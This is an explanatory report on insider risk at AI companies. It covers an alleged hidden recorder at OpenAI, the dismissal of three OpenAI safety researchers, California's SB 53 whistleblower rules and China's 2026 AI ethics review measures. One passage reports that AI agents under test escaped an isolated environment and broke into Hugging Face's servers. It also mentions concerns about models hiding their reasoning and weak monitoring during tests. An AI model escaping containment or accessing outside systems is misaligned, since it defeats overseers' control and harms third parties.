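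According to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026), only executives and their assistants could book the room, and Alfozan had no authority to enter it. A booking rule does not stop anyone from entering an empty room. Prosecutors have relied on footage that placed him near the room from 2:18 to 6:30 p.m. on 28 September. Records from a badge lock would have been better evidence, but the published accounts mention none, which suggests that the door had no such lock or that its records did not show him going in. If the room was open, OpenAI needed to control who could enter it as well as who could book it.

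The lack of a camera in the room is easier to defend. Executives and visiting officials may not want their conversations filmed, and an insider could misuse the footage. A camera outside the room, facing the door, would avoid most of these problems and still show who went in when no meeting was scheduled.

The complaint describes a thumb-sized circuit board with a microphone, wrapped in toilet paper. The board was listed on Amazon for $24. Between 24 and 30 September, somebody used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to ask for help building a recorder, encrypting its memory card and adding a second and third unit. Prosecutors link the account to Alfozan through shared identifiers and internet addresses, and have not charged his wife. The complaint does not name the chatbot, and if it was another company's, OpenAI could not have seen these prompts.

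### Two days or three weeks

Staff found the recorder about two days after it was installed, during what Antena 3 describes as a routine check. This is evidence that a control operated, whereas in the Ring and xAI cases colleagues or users noticed the problem first.

But the two days are only how long that recorder was in place on that occasion. In a 23 November filing, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026". The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026) adds that some had AI-generated transcripts, and that he appeared to have uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox, an online storage service.

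Antena 3 reports a total of more than 160 hours of audio, with dozens of meetings recorded in three weeks. That averages almost 11 hours per working day, so if most of the audio came from OpenAI, a recorder must have run unattended for long periods. The device staff found ran on software compiled on 28 September. Either an earlier recorder made most of the files or he had reprogrammed the same one, and the published accounts don't show which.

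If the recordings go back that far, the routine checks missed something. Suppose a recorder was in the room on 10 of the 15 working days. A check on one random day would miss it a third of the time, and three independent checks would all miss it only about 4% of the time. Weekly checks of that room should therefore have found it sooner, unless he was recording somewhere else or carrying a device in and out. Outsiders could judge this better if OpenAI published how often it checked the room before 30 September. OpenAI has also said it had evidence that he planned to put recorders in other parts of the building, so the results of any search of the other rooms are just as important.

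During the first investigation, OpenAI copied the recorder's memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of the files, so in mid-October nobody could say publicly whether the recorder had captured any conversations. The suspect's computer later provided the answer.

### Cutting off a suspect or watching him

A company that suspects an insider can cut off all access at once or leave the person in place and watch. Cutting access limits further harm but warns the suspect, who may destroy files, agree on a story with others or leave the country. Watching can produce much better evidence and reveal accomplices, but the suspect can keep taking things in the meantime, and the people whose secrets are at risk usually have no say in the decision.

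An earlier case at Twitter shows the danger of confronting somebody too early. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* describes allegations that two employees passed user information to Saudi representatives. One of them, Ali Alzabarah, told his superiors that he had looked at the data out of curiosity. According to Brewminate's (2026) account of the complaint, he left the San Francisco office on 2 December 2015 and resigned by email the next day, on his way to Saudi Arabia. Twitter ended his access but lost the chance to have him arrested.

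On 30 September 2026 OpenAI had a recorder, an unreadable memory card and no footage of anyone planting the device, so at first it may not have known whose access to cut off. The company says it used its own AI models to work out where the device came from and which employee had planted it, but it has not said when it identified the employee. The new camera may therefore have either identified the culprit or confirmed a suspicion. At 1:20 p.m. on 5 October it filmed Alfozan checking behind the television, which is far stronger evidence than footage of him near the door.

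After that, OpenAI had less to gain by waiting. Security staff had searched his bag the same day and found his identification and a second recorder of the same type. They took out the recorder, and he collected the bag from lost property at around noon on 6 October. In his written complaint, which Gioino quotes, he listed a credit card, about $500 in cash, earphones, sunglasses and a power bank as stolen, but no recorder. If the recorder was his, he had probably noticed that it was gone and could guess that somebody had found it. For the next three days, OpenAI may have had the disadvantages of both approaches, with a suspect who had been alerted and still worked there.

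There were good reasons not to dismiss Alfozan immediately. He, his wife and another relative had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia, though his lawyer says he had booked the trip beforehand. The FBI also needed time to prepare a complaint. Dismissing him at the moment of arrest left him no time to leave or wipe his computer, which later supplied most of the evidence about what he had recorded. But the delay also gave him more time to copy the recordings elsewhere, and nobody has said publicly when the Dropbox uploads happened.

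A company does not have to choose one extreme. It can reduce a suspect's access in steps, starting with whatever would do the most damage if stolen:

1. Move sensitive meetings out of the affected room without announcing why.
2. Remove access to model weights and customer data, under cover of a routine review of everybody's permissions.
3. Record everything the suspect opens or copies, and have somebody read the records daily.
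4. Block the remaining accounts and the office badge at the moment of arrest or interview.

OpenAI may have done something like this. The public record shows that it copied the memory card, installed the camera, took the second recorder and finally dismissed him. It does not appear to have said whether it restricted his access to files between 30 September and 9 October, and he could evidently still enter the building on 5 and 6 October. Without knowing whether and when it restricted his file access, outsiders can't judge how much risk the company accepted to gather its evidence.

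### What OpenAI's assurance covered

On 13 October OpenAI said it had "no indications" at that time that the employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The value of this statement, like that of Meta's similar one, depends on how likely the company's checks were to find misuse.

Later evidence gives it some support. By 23 November investigators had examined Alfozan's computer and phone, and prosecutors seeking to keep him in jail had strong reason to mention any stolen code or weights. But the reported contents of their filing are recordings, transcripts and photographs. Weights are also very large files, so copying them out should be easier to notice than copying a document.

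The assurance did not cover conversations or business documents, however, which prosecutors say he took. Prosecutors found a photograph on his phone of what appears to be a confidential term sheet for a "strategic partnership" between OpenAI and another company. Access logs do not record such photographs. At least one recording reportedly captured a meeting with representatives of a foreign government. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether it has told that government, or the partner company, what may have leaked.

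"Improperly" is as ambiguous here as it was in Meta's statement. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters report based on five people familiar with the matter, says that anyone who could open OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many company projects. An engineer who read those details and repeated them to someone else might leave no trace of improper access. The sources are anonymous, and former staff may have grievances, but they describe warnings that began before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022.

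OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said the company's recent actions showed the security programme "doing its job". The discovery on 30 September and the quick identification of a suspect support that claim, but if prosecutors are right that the recording went undetected for three weeks, that would count against it.

If leaks become rarer in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much of the change came from better protection of meeting rooms. In August, before anyone found the recorder, OpenAI reportedly moved a quarter of its production engineers to work on security infrastructure. On the day of Alfozan's arrest, it also announced that it had dismissed three researchers over confidential information in a separate matter. The dismissals may have made other staff more cautious.

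## OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers over confidential information

OpenAI dismissed three AI safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, around 1 October 2026, about a week before the FBI arrested Alfozan. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information but does not accuse them of spying. The researchers say the accusation was a pretext for removing people who had raised safety concerns. The dispute is relevant to insider risk because a confidentiality rule that stops leaks can also deter staff from reporting danger.

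### How the leak inquiry reached them

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, examine its records of the attack. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, to help analyse the logs.

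Many AI models write out their reasoning as they work, and staff can read it to catch misbehaviour. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models that hide this reasoning. He says he discussed a proposal with a board member and a senior executive, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. He also sent Greenblatt a copy without company secrets, and says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt.

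On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry. Its security staff called in several employees, including the three researchers, and asked those three to unlock their personal phones. Some of the three had set their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

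### Two accounts

OpenAI first said, without naming anyone, that three people had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* reports that this included work involving an outside evaluator. OpenAI later said that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with outside evaluators, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI also shared a memo in which a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." A spokeswoman said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The company has not published what the information was.

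The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says managers told him verbally that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni says they told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang says they cited her repeated access to an executive's email. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. In their open letter of 8 October, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they also deny being The Information's source and say that the article damaged their work on limits that all companies would accept.

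METR declined to comment on the dismissals to the US broadcaster NPR, but told the Journal that it takes confidentiality seriously. It has since hired Greenblatt, who denies leaking to The Information.

### What evidence would settle it

No one disputes that OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with METR, that some of the researchers used an app OpenAI had not approved, or that Wang could open an executive's email. The disagreements are about what the rules allowed and why OpenAI acted.

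| Question | OpenAI | The researchers | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did contact with outsiders break a rule? | They violated "clear policies" | OpenAI was still writing the rules during the Hugging Face inquiry | The written policy, with the date of each version |
| Did Balesni have permission? | No public answer | Yes, to speak to Greenblatt | The approval and its terms |
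| Did anyone share secrets? | They mishandled sensitive information | No | The documents they sent, checked against a list of what was confidential at the time |
| What did Wang do wrong? | The access itself was not the problem | She opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it within minutes | The mailbox log, her requests to IT and her message to the executive |
| Did their views on safety play a part? | No | Yes | How OpenAI treated other staff who broke the same rules |

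Wang's case should be the easiest to check. She says OpenAI gave her the access so that she could help with recruiting, and that she asked IT nearly a year earlier to remove it. If so, this was privilege creep that she had tried to fix. Since OpenAI says it did not object to the access, its complaint must concern what she opened or what she did with it. A mailbox log could show whether she opened one message or many.

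The deleted Signal messages are harder to interpret. Korbak calls automatic deletion basic security practice in Silicon Valley. If 60% of innocent researchers and 90% of leakers used it, finding it on the phone of someone investigators thought 10% likely to be a leaker would raise their estimate only to about 14%. But the setting also destroyed messages that might have cleared the researchers, and a company has a fair reason to want work conversations kept where it can review them.

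All three had publicly criticised the pace of AI development, but this is weaker evidence of a pretext than it may seem, because staff whose job is to talk to outside safety groups are both more likely to hold such views and more often affected by rules about outside contact. The researchers mention that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition to slow frontier development, and nothing public suggests that OpenAI dismissed people just for signing. As late as 11 September, Korbak posted that he was "very happy" to be allowed to say how unhappy he was with OpenAI. It would be more informative to compare the three with the other employees whom security staff interviewed in September. If some of those employees had used Signal in the same way, had said little about safety and kept their jobs, the researchers' account would become much more likely.

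OpenAI has dismissed people over outside contact before. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reports that the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He also maintains that he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board. The precedent gives both sides some support. It suggests that OpenAI did not invent a strict rule in 2026, but it also makes the 2026 case the second dispute in which someone who had raised concerns lost their job over a document or a conversation.

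The blogger thezvi, who is very critical of OpenAI, accepts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that legal, ethical and practical reasons could prevent a company from explaining a dismissal. Those reasons do not apply to OpenAI's policy on confidential information, which it could publish without discussing any individual.

On 29 October, 20 House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, requesting much of the missing evidence, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. They asked him to explain by 13 November what the three researchers had shared, with whom and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

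### Fewer leaks, and fewer warnings

OpenAI has good reasons to restrict what staff tell outsiders. A competitor could copy a leaked model design, and an employee who thinks a disclosure is harmless may be wrong. But companies also depend on the same staff to report misuse to them. At Ring, a colleague exposed the man who watched 81 women, and at Meta, an engineer's notice revealed that the first fix had failed.

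A dismissal that frightens staff can therefore reduce the number of cases a company records much more than it reduces misuse. Suppose staff misuse data 40 times a year, monitoring catches 10% of the cases and colleagues report another 30%, so the company records 16. It then dismisses somebody abruptly and without explanation. Misuse falls to 36 cases because some people become more careful. Monitoring still catches 10%, but colleagues now report only another 10%. The company records about 7 cases, fewer than half as many, although misuse has fallen by only a tenth.

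It is unknown whether anything like this has happened at OpenAI. Korbak says that former colleagues are afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. This is second-hand evidence from someone with a stake in the dispute, but frightened employees would be unlikely to say so publicly. The lawmakers' letter gives one reason to take the risk seriously. Citing The New York Times, the lawmakers write that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

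The US government faced the same problem with its Insider Threat Program, which President Obama ordered in 2011 after Chelsea Manning gave secret files to WikiLeaks. Critics said the programme left too little room for whistleblowers because it encouraged employees to report colleagues' suspicious behaviour without making clear how agencies would tell whistleblowers from leakers. Senator Chuck Grassley pressed the FBI on this point in 2014. Obama's order exempted lawful whistleblowing, but that does little for an employee who expects a security investigation before anyone rules on whether the exemption applies.

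### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the most relevant AI law for staff in San Francisco. It bars AI developers above a certain size from adopting or enforcing any policy or contract that prevents certain employees from reporting certain dangers, and from retaliating against those employees for doing so.

SB 53's main whistleblower protection is for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, LawAI calls the definition unclear but thinks it probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety. Legislators removed contractors from the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, so it does not protect them. The hundreds of contractors whom OpenAI reportedly hired to read ChatGPT conversations would therefore have to rely on other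 laws.

To be protected by SB 53, a covered employee must also reasonably believe that the developer is breaking the law's safety and transparency rules or is creating a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". That term means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model escaping its developer's control. An employee reading customers' chats is a serious harm but falls well short of this. California's general whistleblower law may still protect an engineer who reports it, since that law covers all employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law.

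Finally, the report has to go to a recipient named in the law. The text on FindLaw lists the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, and a covered colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

Under these terms, SB 53 probably would not protect Balesni's messages to Greenblatt, whatever they contained. His conversations with a senior executive, and Korbak's complaints inside OpenAI about monitoring, are more likely to be protected if the danger they described was specific and serious enough. If a court found that a protected report had contributed to a dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. It would need much the same evidence as outsiders need now, especially evidence of how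 it had treated similar breaches.

Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. LawAI points out that employees can use the channel if they have a good-faith belief, but are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause, which is a higher bar. Someone whose identity comes out could therefore have used the channel properly and still have no claim under this section. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is little for OpenAI, but an employee can also sue for damages or ask a court to block a dismissal. In deciding whether to block it, the court must consider the chilling effect on other staff.

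The EU's AI Act instead applies the bloc's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors as well as employees and, as LawAI notes, family members, whom SB 53 does not protect. The directive would offer little protection to OpenAI staff in California.

### Testing a confidentiality rule

A company should first find out whether staff can tell what the rule permits. It could write ten realistic situations, have its lawyers decide each one, and put the same questions to a random sample of staff. For example, it could ask whether an engineer may tell METR that its access is too narrow, or whether someone may send a proposal to an outside researcher after removing the secrets. Staff who would share something the rule forbids are a leak risk, and staff who would keep quiet about something it allows are evidence of a chilling effect. The company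 should count both kinds of error, because trying to reduce the first might make the second worse.

Written lists of permitted disclosures make such a test possible. In October, Anthropic told staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, including the architecture, or internal design, of its models. That rule is much easier to follow than an instruction to use good judgement. But it excludes the subject Balesni wanted outside help with, so a company that adopts it needs another route, such as an official who can hear concerns about secret designs. OpenAI now has partial rules as well. Under its November agreement with the evaluator Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with staff whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*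 (2026). This rule is also clear, but an employee with a complaint about management may not want management to know about the conversation.

Who approves outside contact matters as much as the wording of the rule. A manager who also runs the project under criticism can refuse permission to avoid embarrassment. A company can check for this by listing every request to speak to an outside group, who decided it and how long they took. Any approval should be in writing and state its limits, so that neither side has to rely on memory in a dispute.

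A dismissed employee also needs a way to appeal to someone outside the chain of command that made the decision, and can hardly appeal without written reasons. The three researchers say they received no written reasons. They addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two other oversight bodies, but no public account shows that any of them reviewed the dismissals.

The last test is whether reporting falls after a dismissal. OpenAI's directors should already receive quarterly information from the anonymous channel, so they could compare the months before and after October 2026. If the channel normally receives 20 reports a quarter, a fall to 10 or fewer would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. If it normally receives 4, a fall to 2 or fewer would happen by chance about 25% of the time, so the directors would learn very little from it.

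Even a large fall in safety reports could have a cause other than the dismissals, because Alfozan's arrest came just over a week later and probably made everyone at OpenAI more guarded. If complaints about unrelated matters, such as expenses or harassment, hold steady while safety reports halve, fear of speaking about safety is a likely explanation. Tracking the share of signed reports can also help, since frightened staff may keep reporting but stop giving their names.

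## China's 2026 rules on ethics review inside AI organisations

Meta's employees complained that nobody showed them a completed review of the plan to record their computers. In China, some AI projects now need an ethics review before they start, normally by a committee inside the organisation. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) reports that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and nine other departments released trial measures on these reviews on 3 April 2026. The official Chinese text is dated 20 March, and the measures took effect on issue.

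### What the measures added

The 2026 measures build on general ones from 2023 that cover all the sciences. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated them as *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). The 2023 measures already required organisations doing ethically sensitive AI research to have an ethics committee. They also listed seven kinds of work, three involving AI, that outside experts must examine after the committee has approved it.

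The 2026 measures keep those three, add criteria and paperwork specific to AI, and rely on the 2023 measures for the rest. For example, the 2023 measures, but not the 2026 text, require committee members to step aside when they have a conflict of interest and require two-thirds of the votes for a decision.

MIIT published a draft for comment in August 2025, which CSET translated in *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026). The final version differs from the draft in several ways that matter for insider risk.

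| Subject | Draft, August 2025 | Final measures, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have a committee | Organisations with the necessary means | Organisations whose AI research involves sensitive ethical areas |
| Risks the applicant must assess | Those from intended use, misuse and abuse | Those from expected use |
| Details of data in the application | Types, sources, and methods of acquisition and cleaning | Sources and methods of acquisition |
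| Privacy | Not a separate criterion | One of six criteria |
| Outside service centres | No rule against reviewing and re-reviewing the same project | One centre cannot do both |
| Laws named for penalties | The law on scientific and technological progress | The same law, plus those on cybersecurity, data security and personal information |

Most of these changes strengthen the protection of personal data, but the change to the risk assessment weakens the link with insider risk. The draft would have required applicants to consider how people might misuse the technology. That probably meant customers more than staff, but it would have given a committee an obvious place to ask about both. The final measures don't require applicants to address misuse, although a committee can still raise it because it must judge whether a project's risks are reasonable. MIIT's published explanation of the measures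 gives no reason for the change.

### From application to decision

Ethics review under the 2026 rules covers AI research and development in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Only organisations whose research involves "sensitive" areas must have a review committee, and neither set of measures defines the word. An organisation without a capable committee can commission a service centre, which a local authority or ministry sets up within an existing institution. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an unofficial English translation, describes committees as compulsory for every organisation that develops AI, which is broader than the articles require.

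The person in charge of a project has to assess its risks and apply for review. The system therefore depends on that person recognising and admitting that the project needs review.

A committee has at least seven members, who serve renewable terms of up to five years. They must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, as well as people of different genders and people from other organisations. The measures don't specify how many members must be outsiders. The employer provides staff, offices and money, and must make sure the committee can work independently.

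At least five members must attend a full review, and two-thirds of those present must support the decision. If five attend, four must agree, so two can block an approval or a refusal. The 2023 measures require members from each category to attend, including people from other organisations. The 2026 version of this rule refers to an article that names only the four kinds of expertise. Read literally, it would allow a committee to approve an AI project with no outsider present, although a court or ministry might read the older requirement into it.

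The application has three main parts:

1. A plan of the project, including its staff, funding, algorithms, data sources, tests, expected products and intended users.
2. An assessment of its ethical risks, with plans for monitoring them, preventing harm and responding to emergencies.
3. A signed commitment to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

The committee can approve the project, require changes and review it again, or refuse it. Geopolitechs translates the second option as "approval after modification", but the Chinese text requires a further review. If the committee has told a team to let fewer people open its data, a second review lets members check that the team has done so. The 2023 measures also allow approval with modifications, and the 2026 wording does not clearly rule that out.

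| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Decision after the committee accepts an application | 30 days, longer for complex cases |
| Appeal by the applicant | 3 working days |
| New decision if the appeal has good grounds | 7 working days |
| Re-review by outside experts, for listed work | 30 days |
| Follow-up review of approved work | Generally at least every 12 months, or every 6 for listed work |
| Emergency review | Generally 72 hours, with 36 for the committee's part if experts must also review |
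| Registration of a new committee, or of approved listed work | 30 days |
| Annual report to the national registration platform | By 31 March |

Appeals go back to the committee or centre that made the decision. Two members can review low-risk projects, small changes to approved plans and routine follow-ups, but the case goes to full review if either has doubts or they disagree. The emergency procedure is for events such as public health crises, and the 2023 measures forbid anyone to use an emergency as an excuse to avoid review or lower its standards.

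Re-review by outside experts applies to the development of three kinds of system:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications able to mobilise public opinion or steer social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations with risks to safety or health

The province organises the expert panel for most companies, and the relevant ministry organises it for centrally controlled state enterprises. The panel includes at least five specialists in the field, along with experts in areas such as ethics and law. Nobody from the original committee may take part, and two-thirds of the whole panel must agree. The company's committee then makes the final decision based on the panel's opinion.

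Expert re-review is the strongest outside check in the system, but it has a large exemption. A project can skip it if registration, filing or approval rules for generative AI, recommendation algorithms or synthetic media already apply to the project and cover ethics. MIIT says the exemption reduces the burden on companies. It could also mean that many public chatbots, which hold some of the most sensitive user data, never go before an expert panel. Whether that matters depends on how closely the regulator applying those other rules examines ethics.

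The 2026 measures set no fines. Authorities punish violations under the four laws that the measures name, and the 2023 measures list what counts as a violation. Organisations and their staff must not obtain approval by fraud, start work without approval, go beyond what the committee approved or obstruct a review. Committee members must not falsify papers, show favouritism or neglect their duties. The organisation investigates violations by its own staff first, but a higher authority investigates if the organisation or its leaders are under suspicion.

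### Provisions on data, staff and conflicts of interest

Several articles are relevant to insiders, although most of them have other purposes.

| Subject | What the 2026 measures require | What the 2023 measures add |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Applicants state where data comes from and how they obtain it; the committee checks how they choose training data | Consent forms where people are research subjects; compliance with data security law; monitoring and emergency plans for data |
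| Privacy | The committee checks for sufficient protection when staff collect, store, process and use private data | Members must not disclose or reuse personal information they learn about during a review |
| Records | The committee checks for logs that make data, algorithms, models and systems traceable at every stage | Files that make the review itself traceable |
| Staff conduct | Applicants describe the staff; the committee checks their qualifications; the person in charge reports changes in risk | Regular ethics training for staff |
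| Conflicts of interest | Outside advisers must have no direct interest and cannot vote | Applicants declare conflicts; members and re-review experts step aside where the rules require it |

It is unclear whether every AI project needs a conflict-of-interest declaration. The 2026 list of application documents omits it, but that list covers only the main items. Projects on the re-review list do need one, because their applicants must submit the documents required by the 2023 measures, which include the declaration.

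Neither set of measures limits how many people may open an organisation's data, or requires two-person approval for changes or review of the logs. The laws on data security and personal information may impose some of these duties, but the ethics committee does not have to check for each one. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the concerns behind the system include algorithmic discrimination and users' emotional dependence on AI. Those harms come from how a product works and can occur even when every employee follows the rules.

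### Which insider harms a committee can reach

A committee cannot catch misuse that nobody declares, but it can reduce insider risk through the plan itself.

The clearest example is needless data collection. A committee at Meta could have asked why AI agents learning to use menus needed employees' private messages. If Meta had never collected the messages, they could not have ended up in tables that the whole company could open.

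A committee can also object to broad access if the plan shows it. Suppose a plan lets 400 people open users' conversations, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of misusing them in a given year. If they act independently, there is about a 55% chance that at least one of them will. Cutting the number to 40 lowers the chance to about 8%, assuming the people who lose access are as likely to misuse it as those who keep it. Ring let hundreds of contractors open customers' videos, and a committee that saw this in a plan could have asked why. But the Chinese application form doesn't require applicants to state how many people will have access, so a committee member has to think to ask.

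Changes to a project are harder to control. The person in charge must report changes in risk, but someone who has quietly widened access may not want to. With annual reviews, an unreported change made at a random time will go unreviewed for six months on average, or three months for listed work. Some problems end much sooner. The records at Meta were exposed for at least four days, and a four-day period has only about a 1% chance of including an annual review.

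Committees could close much of this gap by using the logs that projects must keep. At each follow-up, a member could compare the people who opened the data with those named in the application, and ask about anyone who appears only in the logs. This would fit committees' existing duties under the 2023 measures, which include checking whether a project has followed its plan and carried out its safeguards.

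Ethics review would probably not have stopped the Ring employee who watched 81 women, the alleged tampering at ByteDance, the edit to Grok's instructions at 3:15 a.m. or the recorder hidden at OpenAI, because all of these could have happened within projects that a careful committee had approved. A committee can at most require other controls as a condition of approval, such as logs that show who changed which file.

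An insider can also keep a whole project secret from the committee. Starting without approval is a violation, but someone has to notice it. Under the 2023 measures, anyone may report a violation to the organisation or the authorities, and the 2026 measures require working channels for such reports. Neither includes protection from retaliation for people who report violations.

Ethics review also creates a small insider risk. An application describes algorithms, data sources and weaknesses, and at least seven people may read it, including some who work elsewhere. The 2023 measures forbid committee members to disclose technical secrets but, like any confidentiality rule, cannot make disclosure impossible.

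### The case for and against self-review

Employees who review their own organisation's projects know its systems and can tell when an application leaves something out. They can also see confidential designs that a company would not show outsiders. An internal committee would therefore give staff like OpenAI's three dismissed researchers somewhere to discuss such a design, provided someone submitted it for review.

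Self-review can also delay a project by only thirty days, which is short for work that may run for a year. Re-review by outside experts can double the delay. The committee sees the plan before the team has collected data or trained a model, when the plan is still easy to change. After training, removing the influence of data that a company should not have collected may mean deleting the model, as Ring's court order required.

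The main objection is that the committee depends on the organisation it reviews. The organisation funds the committee and employs at least some of its members, some of whom may report to the person whose project they are judging. Reviewers who could lose their jobs over a refusal are in much the same position as someone at xAI asked to reject an edit that Elon Musk wanted. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), a study of ethics staff at technology companies, points out that regulation built on internal compliance depends on these employees' judgement and their power inside the company. Some critics it cites call such work "ethics-washing", meaning it improves a company's image without changing its decisions.

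Service centres reduce this dependence but don't remove it. A centre's reviewers do not work for the applicant, but the applicant commissions them and might avoid a centre known for refusing projects. The measures don't assign centres to organisations or require organisations to rotate between them. Organisations working together on a project may also accept each other's reviews, so a partner with a lenient committee could handle the application for all of them.

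The lack of a public record makes these problems harder to detect. The 2023 measures require organisations to publish their review system and procedures, but not individual decisions. Organisations submit each committee's membership, charter and annual report to the government's platform. Neither set of measures requires an organisation to publish how many projects its committee refused or changed, or to have independent auditors examine the committee. Illinois will require independent audits of large developers' safety practices.

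### When the company ignores its board

Axon, the US company that makes Taser stun weapons and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board of outside experts. In May 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a pilot of Project ION, a Taser that could be fitted to drones or robots, according to Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*. Axon then announced that it would develop the weapon for schools and other places where mass shootings might occur, a use the board had never evaluated. The announcement came a week after a gunman killed pupils and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas.

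Barry Friedman, who chaired Axon's ethics board, said in The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) that he had "begged" Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, not to go public with the drone plan without consulting the board, as its operating principles required. Nine of the 12 members resigned within a week. Smith defended the announcement as a contribution to public debate about school safety and said the drone could save lives. Axon had halted the project by the time PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone* reported the resignations.

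The nine board members said in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had seen their influence in some of Axon's earlier decisions. But they had joined knowing that they were "advisory only", and Axon had rejected their advice before.

An ethics committee under China's measures has more formal power than Axon's board had, because an organisation violates the measures if it proceeds without the committee's approval or goes beyond the approved scope. If the measures had applied to Axon and its committee had approved a police pilot, moving the weapon into schools would have needed a new review.

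Axon's board had other strengths, because its members worked elsewhere and could speak publicly. Policing Project's *Axon AI ethics Board* lists the board's published reports on body cameras and licence plate readers, and the departing members later published their reasons for opposing the drone. Chinese committee members may not disclose unpublished information from their reviews without permission. They can resign, but explaining why might break the secrecy rule, and those employed by the organisation would probably have to give up their jobs as well.

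The resignations probably contributed to Axon's decision to halt the project, but the plan had also drawn wide criticism, and nobody can separate the two effects. Publicity gave the board influence over one announcement but no vote on the company's later strategy. The Markup reports that Axon later bought a company that makes drones for the military.

### What is known about how committees perform

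There appear to be no published measurements of whether China's AI ethics committees reduce harm of any kind, including misuse by insiders. The most relevant evidence may come from a government pilot that ran from 1 June to 30 November 2026. According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, each province nominated one or two cities, which had to try out the review procedures, help write standards and submit a closing report. In August, Beijing News cited MIIT as saying that several cities were taking part, but did not give the number of reviews or refusals. No results seem to have been published by early December.

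Good results from the pilot would need careful interpretation, because MIIT planned to reward regions that performed well with publicity, funding and favourable policies, which gives cities a reason to report success. According to SESEC's summary, provincial authorities were to carry out at least three expert re-reviews during the pilot. If a province did exactly three and the experts agreed with the committee every time, the true rate of disagreement could still be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level.

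Liu Junrong, who studies medical ethics at Guangzhou Medical University, told 张 (2026), in *AI与伦理*, that the ability of ethics committees varies widely between institutions. He was discussing medicine, where committees have much more experience than in AI. He also warned researchers against complying only on paper, and stressed that accepting another institution's review does not mean skipping review. WAM's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026) reports that a national society for science and technology ethics, founded in Shanghai in November 2026, plans to offer training and work on standards. This might reduce the differences in ability between committees.

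Research outside China has relied mainly on what practitioners report. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 people who work with AI about whether internal review boards are effective and what makes them succeed or fail. Such interviews can reveal why a board lacks influence, but not how many harmful projects would have gone ahead without it.

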